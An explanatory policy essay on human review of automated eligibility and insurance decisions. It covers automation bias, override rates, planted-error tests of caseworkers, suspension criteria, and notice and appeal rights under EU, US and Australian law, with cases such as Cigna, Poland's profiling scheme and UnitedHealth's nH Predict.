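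The case for rotating work is weaker than it sounds. EU aviation rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images before a break of at least ten minutes, on the theory that attention fades. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested a related measure in a trial of almost 1.2 million women in English breast screening, published in 2016. For some batches of mammograms, the second reader went through the images in reverse order, so that the two readers would not both be tired for the same women. The readers detected cancer in practically the same share of women, 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% without it.

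The office still has reason to rotate caseworkers between reviewing the tool's refusals and deciding claims without it. They keep their skill and don't spend every day on files already marked for refusal. But the office shouldn't count on rotation to raise the share of errors they catch.

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers work separately, as with the two checks on a camera's match. If each caseworker independently corrects 60% of the errors and either can reverse a refusal, together they correct 84%, or 252 of the 300. They also reverse 117 correct refusals, compared with 60 for one caseworker, and the work takes 1,000 hours. Real pairs do worse, because a misleading summary misleads both. In a 2000 study using a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction or to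 miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. The office could keep second reviews for the most serious refusals and hide the first caseworker's decision from the second.

In the same experiment, teaching participants about automation bias reduced the errors they made by following wrong instructions, but not the errors they made by missing what the system left out. A provider that satisfies Article 14(4) by adding a page on automation bias to the manual may therefore help a caseworker reject a bad recommendation, but not notice what the system omitted from page 31. To catch omissions, the caseworker has to open the original documents.

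An office can protect caseworkers who disagree with the tool mostly through ordinary management. If caseworkers have to explain each override to a supervisor but don't have to explain agreeing with the tool, agreeing is safer for their careers. The office can ask for a short reason for every decision, naming the document that settled the case. It can also judge caseworkers on whether later checks confirm their decisions, and drop any targets for how many files they close or how often they agree with the tool.

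### What an override rate can and cannot show

Many organisations track how often reviewers override a system, because the software counts overrides automatically. On the earlier assumptions, the office's caseworkers correct 180 of the 300 wrong refusals and wrongly reverse 60 of the 1,200 right ones. They therefore override 16% of the 1,500 refusals, and 75% of those overrides are right. But they also confirm 120 wrong refusals, so almost one in ten of the 1,260 refusals that reach claimants is wrong even after a fairly good review.

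A rate of 16% looks healthy, yet reviewers could reach it by chance. A team that reversed 16% of cases without reading them would have the same rate:

| | Reads the files | Reverses at random | Reads the files, better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 180 | 48 | 18 |
| Right refusals reversed | 60 | 192 | about 74 |
| Override rate | 16% | 16% | about 6% |
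| Share of overrides that are right | 75% | 20% | about 20% |

The last column shows the same caseworkers reviewing the improved model's decisions. Their override rate falls by more than half, although they read as carefully as before. A manager who set an override target of 16% would push them to reverse even more refusals that were correct.

The August draft from the Colorado Attorney General makes a similar mistake by treating a full reversal of the original decision as an indication that the review was meaningful. By that measure, all 192 of the random team's mistaken reversals would count as evidence of meaningful review, but a caseworker's correct confirmation of a refusal after an hour on the file would not.

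A very low override rate is more informative, because reviewers cannot correct more errors than they override. If they override 1% of outputs and 10% of outputs are wrong, they correct at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override is right. With so few overrides, the review can be working only if the tool is rarely wrong. That may be true, so the low rate alone doesn't show that the review is nominal, but the organisation can check how often the tool is wrong.

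### Warning signs in Poland, Catalonia and at Cigna

Poland began to profile unemployed people in 2014. Staff at job centres interviewed each person and entered the answers into a program, which assigned one of three profiles that determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile could get very little. The government described the program as an aid, and staff could change the profile it assigned. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that staff did so in only 0.58% of cases. If at least one profile in 20 was wrong, staff corrected at most 12% of the errors. Reported reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

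The number of overrides may understate how often clerks disagreed with the profiles. A clerk who thought a profile too harsh could have recorded an answer more generously at the interview, which would not have counted as an override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, determined what data the job centres collected. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

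Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi in its prisons since 2009. It estimates risks such as violence or reoffending, and the results inform decisions on leave and parole. In 2021 the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that staff departed from the tool's risk level in 3.2% of cases. This is weaker evidence of nominal review than the Polish figure, because psychologists, social workers and other staff rate many of the factors themselves. Their judgment is already part of the score, so one would expect them to agree with it fairly often. For the same reason, their agreement isn't an independent check. If a psychologist overrates a prisoner's hostility, that mistake will lead to a high score, which the psychologist will find convincing.

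The later criticism of RisCanvi came from Eticas, an outside organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas interviewed former prisoners and people who worked with the system, and analysed public data. Its 2024 report questioned the tool's reliability and fairness and found that many prisoners did not know about it. Prisoners who don't know they have a score can't point out the mistaken rating behind it, so the review loses what may be its best source of corrections.

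Human review fails most clearly when reviewers have too little time. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that compared diagnoses with a list of the tests and treatments the company would pay for. Doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with about 100,000 hours if they had spent 20 minutes on each claim.

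Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that patients had already had the treatment, so nobody went without care. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since checking a code against a list needs little medical judgment. But in that case the doctors' signatures added nothing, and patients would reasonably have assumed that the doctor who signed their refusal had looked at their case. Patients sued in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed.

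Review times are easy to collect, and times this short are hard to reconcile with careful review. Long times are less useful, because a file can stay open for 20 minutes while the caseworker is at lunch. If managers punish short reviews, caseworkers will learn to leave files open. The office should therefore use short times to find problems, and use other evidence to show that a review is good.

### Planting known errors

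The most direct test is to give reviewers some cases that the office knows to be wrong and count how many they catch. Airports have done this for years with software that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The ICO's audit framework suggests something similar for AI, a "mystery shopper" exercise with deliberately misleading data. For the benefits office, the test could work like this:

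1. Experienced staff choose 50 old claims that clearly qualified, and agree on the right answer without seeing any recommendation.
2. They change the names and other identifying details, and attach a wrong recommendation to refuse, with the kind of reason the tool would give.
3. The office mixes these claims into the normal queue over a month. The caseworkers know that tests happen, but not when or which claims.
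4. The software holds back the results, so that no letter or payment goes out.
5. Staff count the errors caught and then tell the caseworkers what they missed.

The planted claims should copy the tool's real mistakes. If they all contain a crude error, such as another person's payslip, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. The planted claims should also be few enough that reviewers don't notice the increase in errors. Fifty planted errors among 1,550 files raise the share of wrong recommendations from 20% to under 23%, which caseworkers are unlikely to notice. Only 2% of the tool's approvals are wrong, so the same test on approvals must be spread over a longer period. Otherwise, reviewers will see far more errors than usual and probably become more alert.

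Suppose the caseworkers catch 30 of the 50, or 60%. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between samples, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the real catch rate extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 46% to 74%. If they had caught 120 of 200, also 60%, the interval would have been narrower, about 53% to 67%.

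Testing costs little compared with the review. Fifty files at 20 minutes each take about 17 hours and cost about $1,500. The office can repeat the test every month and combine the results as long as the tool, the caseload and the instructions stay the same.

The total can also hide the finding that matters most:

| Type of planted error | Planted | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread payslip | 20 | 18 | 90% |
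| Wrong rule applied | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Evidence missing from the summary | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% |

With these results, the office would need to get caseworkers to open the medical reports, rather than train them further on payslips. It should act on this even though 15 cases are too few for a precise figure.

With 25 caseworkers, each would see only two planted errors on average. Missing both is almost no evidence of how well a person reviews cases, and disciplining people for it would teach everyone to override more often, just in case. The results should go without names to whoever runs the process. Consulting staff before the test is sensible, partly because secret tests can feel like traps, and employment law in some countries requires it.

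Planted errors show only how many mistakes of a known kind the reviewers catch. The office should also plant claims with correct recommendations to check whether reviewers reverse correct refusals. To find errors that nobody has thought to plant, specialists need to decide a random sample of reviewed claims again from the original documents, without seeing what the tool or the caseworker decided. Where they disagree with the result, they should discuss the case before calling it an error, because some claims are close and the specialist may be wrong.

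### When failed tests should stop the use

An office should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be easy to find reasons to wait another month. A cost-benefit calculation is a poor way to set that standard. On the earlier figures, reviewing a refusal is worth its cost once caseworkers catch 12.5% of the errors. But at that rate more than 260 families a month would still lose a benefit they are entitled to, which is a reason to doubt the whole arrangement even if it is better than having no review.

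A more defensible minimum is that the office wrongly refuses no more claims than it did before it bought the tool. If caseworkers wrongly refused 150 claims a month then, and the tool now makes 300 wrong recommendations a month, they have to catch at least half of these to do no worse. Catching 30 out of 50 in a test does not show that they can, because the interval begins at 46%. The office could carry on while it runs a larger test, in which 120 out of 200 would be enough. If the caseworkers caught only 15 out of 50, the interval would run from about 17% to 43%, entirely below half. The review would have failed, and more testing would only delay the response.

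Instead of switching everything off, the office could keep paying recommended approvals, if its audits of them are satisfactory, and hide the tool's recommendation in the other cases so that caseworkers decide from the file. Caseworkers would soon guess that every file in that queue was a recommended refusal, so the office should mix in some recommended approvals. Adding 500 brings the work to 2,000 files, or about 667 hours, a month. If the office can't find the extra 167 hours, it can mix in fewer approvals, but it should not cut the time for each file.

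Some findings should stop the tool from influencing refusals at once, without waiting for another test:

- Caseworkers can't see the documents on which the recommendation rests.
- They lack the authority to reverse it, or managers have penalised people who did.
- Reviews typically last a few seconds.
- Caseworkers almost always miss one kind of serious error, and the office can't yet filter it out.
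- The tool has changed so much that earlier test results no longer apply.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions, must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend its use. If reviewers fail a test, that could well be such a reason, since the provider may have relied on human review to keep the risk acceptable.

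A named person outside the claims team should receive the test results directly and have the power to suspend the tool, so that the decision does not rest only with the manager whose budget depends on the tool's savings. The same person should approve the tool's return to use, after a new test under normal workloads with the staff, time and screens the office will have.

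## Notice, appeal and correction for the people affected

Even after a fairly good review, 120 of the 1,260 refusals that the benefits office sends out each month are wrong. The office doesn't know which ones, so it depends on claimants to tell it. To get a wrong refusal put right, a claimant has to get through five steps:

1. They learn of the refusal in time to act, and learn that software played a part in it.
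2. They find out which facts and rules led to it.
3. If a fact is wrong, the office corrects it.
4. Someone with the authority to change the decision considers it again.
5. The office pays what it owes and repairs any other damage, such as a debt it has passed to a collector.

If there are five steps from notice to correction and four in five people get through each one, only about a third reach the end. In Michigan, some people did not get past the first step because they learned of the fraud finding against them only after the appeal deadline.

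### What each law offers

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can learn | Human reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22(3) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or consent |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | No |
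| Colorado | Adverse outcomes that a tool materially influenced | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days; details of the tool and the data on request | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| California | Significant decisions in which a tool replaces human judgment | How the tool used the person's data, and its output, on request | Yes, unless people can opt out of the tool or another exception applies |
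| US credit law | Refusals and other adverse decisions on credit | The specific main reasons | No |
| M-25-21 | High-impact uses by federal agencies | No separate duty to notify the person | "When appropriate" |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | Decisions by or with computer programs that could significantly affect someone | A general description in the privacy policy | No |

In the EU, a claimant's rights depend on whether a human took part in the decision. When a solely automated decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If a statute authorises the decision, as it would for most public benefits, that statute must provide the safeguards.

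If a caseworker really decides with the tool's help, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, and the claimant has to turn to Article 86 of the AI Act. This entitles people to an explanation from the deployer if they consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't entitle them to a new decision, which they have to seek under national law. The right to an explanation doesn't apply if the provider has validly exempted the system from the high-risk category. Because the right depends on that category, people probably can't use it before 2 December 2027. From then on, deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Whether the caseworker or the tool decided, the claimant can use the GDPR to see and correct the personal data behind the decision.

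The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI. One change would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may automate a decision, while keeping the right to human intervention. It would also make clear that a contract can justify automation even if a person could have made the decision. Another would let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. This change may matter more to affected people, because a claimant often wants the data to win an appeal. Anyone relying on the current wording should check whether the EU has adopted either change.

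Colorado's law covers more of the five steps, and the person doesn't have to ask for the first explanation. The Colorado General Assembly's text requires the deployer to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and to explain how to correct data and request a review. People can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. That limit does little harm if the deployer recalculates the score from the corrected facts, as the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require.

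The statute doesn't define "commercially reasonable". The draft lists factors to weigh, including the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, the cost of the review and the deployer's size. It puts the burden of proof on the deployer and presumes that a review is reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". If an office refuses a benefit, paying the arrears later doesn't undo an eviction, though a deployer could argue that it makes the refusal reversible. The draft's example supports the claimant, since it applies the presumption to a landlord's refusal to renew a lease.

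The Colorado Department of Law would give the deployer 45 days to complete the review and require it to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. The suspension protects someone whose benefit is about to stop. A new claimant has no payments to continue, so they need an interim payment or a much faster review. The rules adopted in November may differ.

The law also has large exceptions. It treats many insurers as compliant because a separate state insurance law covers them, and most of it doesn't apply to health plans and healthcare providers subject to the federal health privacy law. A patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment will usually have to rely on other rules.

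For decades, US lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, disclose any score it used, and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Neither law entitles the applicant to have a person reconsider the application. The notices therefore help applicants find false entries in a credit file more than they help them challenge a bad inference from true entries.

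Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's regulations provide for a human appeal or an opt-out but don't mention correction, although the state's privacy law has a general right to correct data.

The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced required federal agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, but M-25-21 doesn't. Other laws often require a benefits agency to tell claimants that it has refused them, but not necessarily that it used AI. A claimant who doesn't know that a program read their payslip is unlikely to suggest that the program made a mistake.

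Australia's new duty is weaker still. Organisations under its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of personal information their programs use for significant decisions, and which kinds of decisions those programs make or substantially assist. During Robodebt, the department could have accurately stated in such a policy that it used tax data to check benefit payments. That might have given lawyers and journalists a place to start investigating, but no recipient could have learned from it that their own debt was false.

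### How much an explanation must explain

The EU's leading case on explanations of automated decisions began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was actually good. She asked how the check had worked. Since the *SCHUFA* ruling, a credit agency can itself be responsible for an automated decision when the company using its score relies heavily on it.

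According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (paragraph 66, quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz-notizen). Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because few people could use it. The court suggested that a company might instead say how far different data would have changed the result.

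The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy with a language model, because the reason it generates may have played no part in its output. The office can avoid this problem by having the caseworker decide from the documents and tell the claimant the reason for that decision.

The ruling also shows how slow this route is. The Vienna court referred the case in February 2022, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, so the customer waited three years for an answer on the law alone. Most people would have switched to another phone company rather than pursue a case for that long.

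### Two notices for the same refusal

A busy office might send this:

> We have assessed your claim. Unfortunately, you do not meet the eligibility criteria. Our assessment combined advanced technology with human oversight. If you are dissatisfied, you may contact us.

All of it may be true, but the claimant can't tell what to dispute. A useful notice could read:

> We refused your claim of 2 April because we counted your income for March as $2,140, and the limit is $2,000. This figure comes from your payslip dated 28 March and includes $190 marked "travel". If your employer was paying back your travel costs, that money does not count, and your income would be $1,950, which is below the limit. A computer program read your documents and recommended refusal. A caseworker checked them and made the decision. You can ask for a copy of everything they used. If you think we are wrong, you can call,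 write or visit the office by 30 May. You only need to say "please look again". A note from your employer would help, but you do not have to send one. A different caseworker will read your documents without using the program and answer within 14 days. If you tell us that you cannot pay for rent or food while you wait, we will decide on an emergency payment within two working days. If we were wrong, we will pay you from 2 April.

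The second paragraph is the most important because it gives the claimant the one fact that could change the result. Someone who has just lost an income shouldn't have to work out the rules on travel costs without help. The sentence about the caseworker belongs in the letter only if it is true.

The first notice would fail under Colorado's August draft, which treats a reference to internal standards as too vague. The draft would also require the deployer to disclose any score that was a main reason for the outcome, and to send the notice through two channels, such as email and post, if it has both. A second channel might have reached people in Michigan who never opened their online accounts. The office can test its letter by showing it to 20 people and asking what they would do to change the decision.

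### Cost, trade secrets and fraud

AFSA, which represents US consumer lenders, objected that businesses might have only two months to train reviewers, give them access to evidence and set up the necessary records (AFSA, 2026). The complaint about the timetable is fair, since Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect, but it is a weaker argument against the duties themselves. A lender that adds the information Colorado requires to its federal credit notice doesn't have to send a second notice.

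CCIA was more worried about the volume of notices. Every notice brings a right to request review, so CCIA argued that notices about routine matters would take staff away from people who had lost a job or been turned down for one. This danger is real, but the statute already excludes low-stakes, routine decisions and requires an explanation only after an adverse outcome.

The cost is modest for the benefits office. Suppose it sends a $2 letter to each of the 1,260 claimants it refuses in a month, and 126 of them ask for a review, which takes an hour at $90. The office then spends about $13,900 a month. If each wrongful refusal costs $2,000, correcting seven of them covers that expense. A shop that turns people down for store cards would find it harder to justify an hour per case, which is a good reason to let the depth of the review vary with the harm.

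Businesses also objected to naming the sources of their data. The October draft required deployers to identify brokers, courts and employers by name, and Crenshaw argued that categories such as "public records" should be enough. But a tenant with a false eviction record needs to know which court or company holds it. Crenshaw's fallback, naming only the direct supplier, is more reasonable, provided that the tenant can then find out from the supplier where it got the record.

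The trade-secret objection has some force for scores. Crenshaw warned that disclosing them could help someone reverse-engineer a model. One applicant's score reveals very little, but a competitor that collected thousands might learn something. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22), the court required a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment describes this as a closed procedure. Colorado lets the deployer withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so. The European method is slower, but it doesn't let the company judge its own claim. The objection should rarely arise for public benefits, because the eligibility rules are law and can't be anyone's secret.

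Explanations can also help fraudsters. If the office says it rejected a payslip because the font was wrong, the next forger will use the right font. The office can instead say, "We could not confirm that you worked for this employer in March." An honest claimant can answer that with a bank statement, while a forger learns little about the detection method. The reviewer should still see the method, since it may have caused the error.

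### What Medicare Advantage appeals show

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. They often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, counted nearly 53 million decisions on requests for approval in 2024. The insurers fully or partly refused about 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals fully or partly succeeded. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software contributed.

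Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 refusals, while some 3.6 million went unchallenged. The 80.7% is not a reliable guide to how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. A doctor is more likely to help with a strong case, and a patient with a weak one may not bother to appeal. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a document that the insurer didn't have before, so the original refusal may have been reasonable.

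Even if every reversal corrected an error, we could learn almost nothing about the overall error rate from the appeals alone. It could be anywhere from about 9% of all refusals, if none of the unchallenged ones was wrong, to 98%, if all of them were.

A random sample gives a much better estimate. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported on a sample of 250 refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved, which is a serious error rate but far below four in five.

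The benefits office could see almost any success rate with exactly the same errors. In each row below, 120 of 1,260 refusals are wrong, or 9.5%, and the office decides every appeal correctly:

| Who tends to appeal | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a good case | 12 of 120 | 3 of 1,140 | 80% |
| Everyone equally | 12 of 120 | 114 of 1,140 | 9.5% |
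| Confident people with a weak case | 3 of 120 | 57 of 1,140 | 5% |

In the first two rows, a tenth of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and all of them win, yet 108 wrongful refusals stay uncorrected. In the third row, 117 stay uncorrected, though a manager who looked only at the 5% success rate might think the office was doing very well.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit over an insurer's algorithm relies on the same doubtful inference. In November 2023, families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the insurer used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for nursing care. They also alleged that the tool had an error rate of over 90%, on the grounds that patients won more than 90% of appeals.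 UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions, which the company bases on Medicare's criteria.

The 90% is not an error rate, for the reasons above. The families also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which is more damaging if correct. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, and an insurer could lose both and still save money on the other 998. The threat of appeals would give it almost no reason to make the tool more accurate.

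In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. He also excused the families from completing Medicare's appeal process first. He did not decide whether any refusal was wrong. There may have been later decisions in the case, which the docket would show.

### Reopening similar cases

Suppose the claimant with the $190 travel payment asks the office to look again, and wins. The tool had counted reimbursed bus fares as income, and the caseworker had missed the error. The same error caused 60 of that month's 120 wrongful refusals.

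If a fault causes 60 people to be wrongly refused, and each has a 10% chance of appealing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will appeal is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 99.8%. On average, though, only six will appeal, and the other 54 will get no remedy. Appeals are therefore very likely to reveal a common fault but will correct few of its effects. They are less likely to reveal a rare fault. If only five people were wrongly refused, the chance of an appeal would be 41%.

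The rights to explanation and review described above depend on the affected person asking, so they don't reach the other 54. Robodebt continued for years in just this way, despite successful appeals. To avoid that, the office needs a routine for every successful appeal:

1. The reviewer records the cause of the error as well as the new result.
2. Someone outside the claims team checks whether the same cause could have affected other people.
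3. If so, the office holds new refusals of that kind and searches its files back to the date when the fault could have begun.
4. It reviews the matching cases without waiting for applications, ignores expired appeal deadlines and pays the arrears.

A search for refusals with a travel payment on the payslip might find 150 a month, 60 of them wrong. Six of those 60 claimants have already appealed. Reviewing the other 144 files at 20 minutes each takes 48 hours and costs $4,320. If the reviewers find all 54 remaining errors, which is realistic when they know which line to read, they prevent $108,000 of harm and reduce the number of uncorrected wrongful refusals from 108 to 54.

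Many errors are one-offs, so a successful appeal doesn't always justify a full search. The office can check 20 similar files first. If the fault affects 40% of them, as here, the check will almost certainly find it. If the fault affects only 5%, the check will miss it about a third of the time, so the office should keep its record of causes and look again when a second appeal uncovers the same one.

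The search also depends on old records. Colorado's three-year minimum will usually be long enough, and the statute mentions version numbers and change logs, which help to date a fault. The EU's six-month minimum for logs may be too short. If a model update introduced the fault eight months ago and the office has deleted all logs older than six months, it can't use them to find the people harmed in the first two months. A fair rule would require the office to keep the records for as long as it could demand money back from a claimant.

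The search may also find people whom the office paid too much. The office should handle those cases separately and check each one before asking for money, or the correction could create new false debts. If the records don't show whom the error affected, the office can write to everyone it refused in that period, describe the mistake and offer to review their cases.
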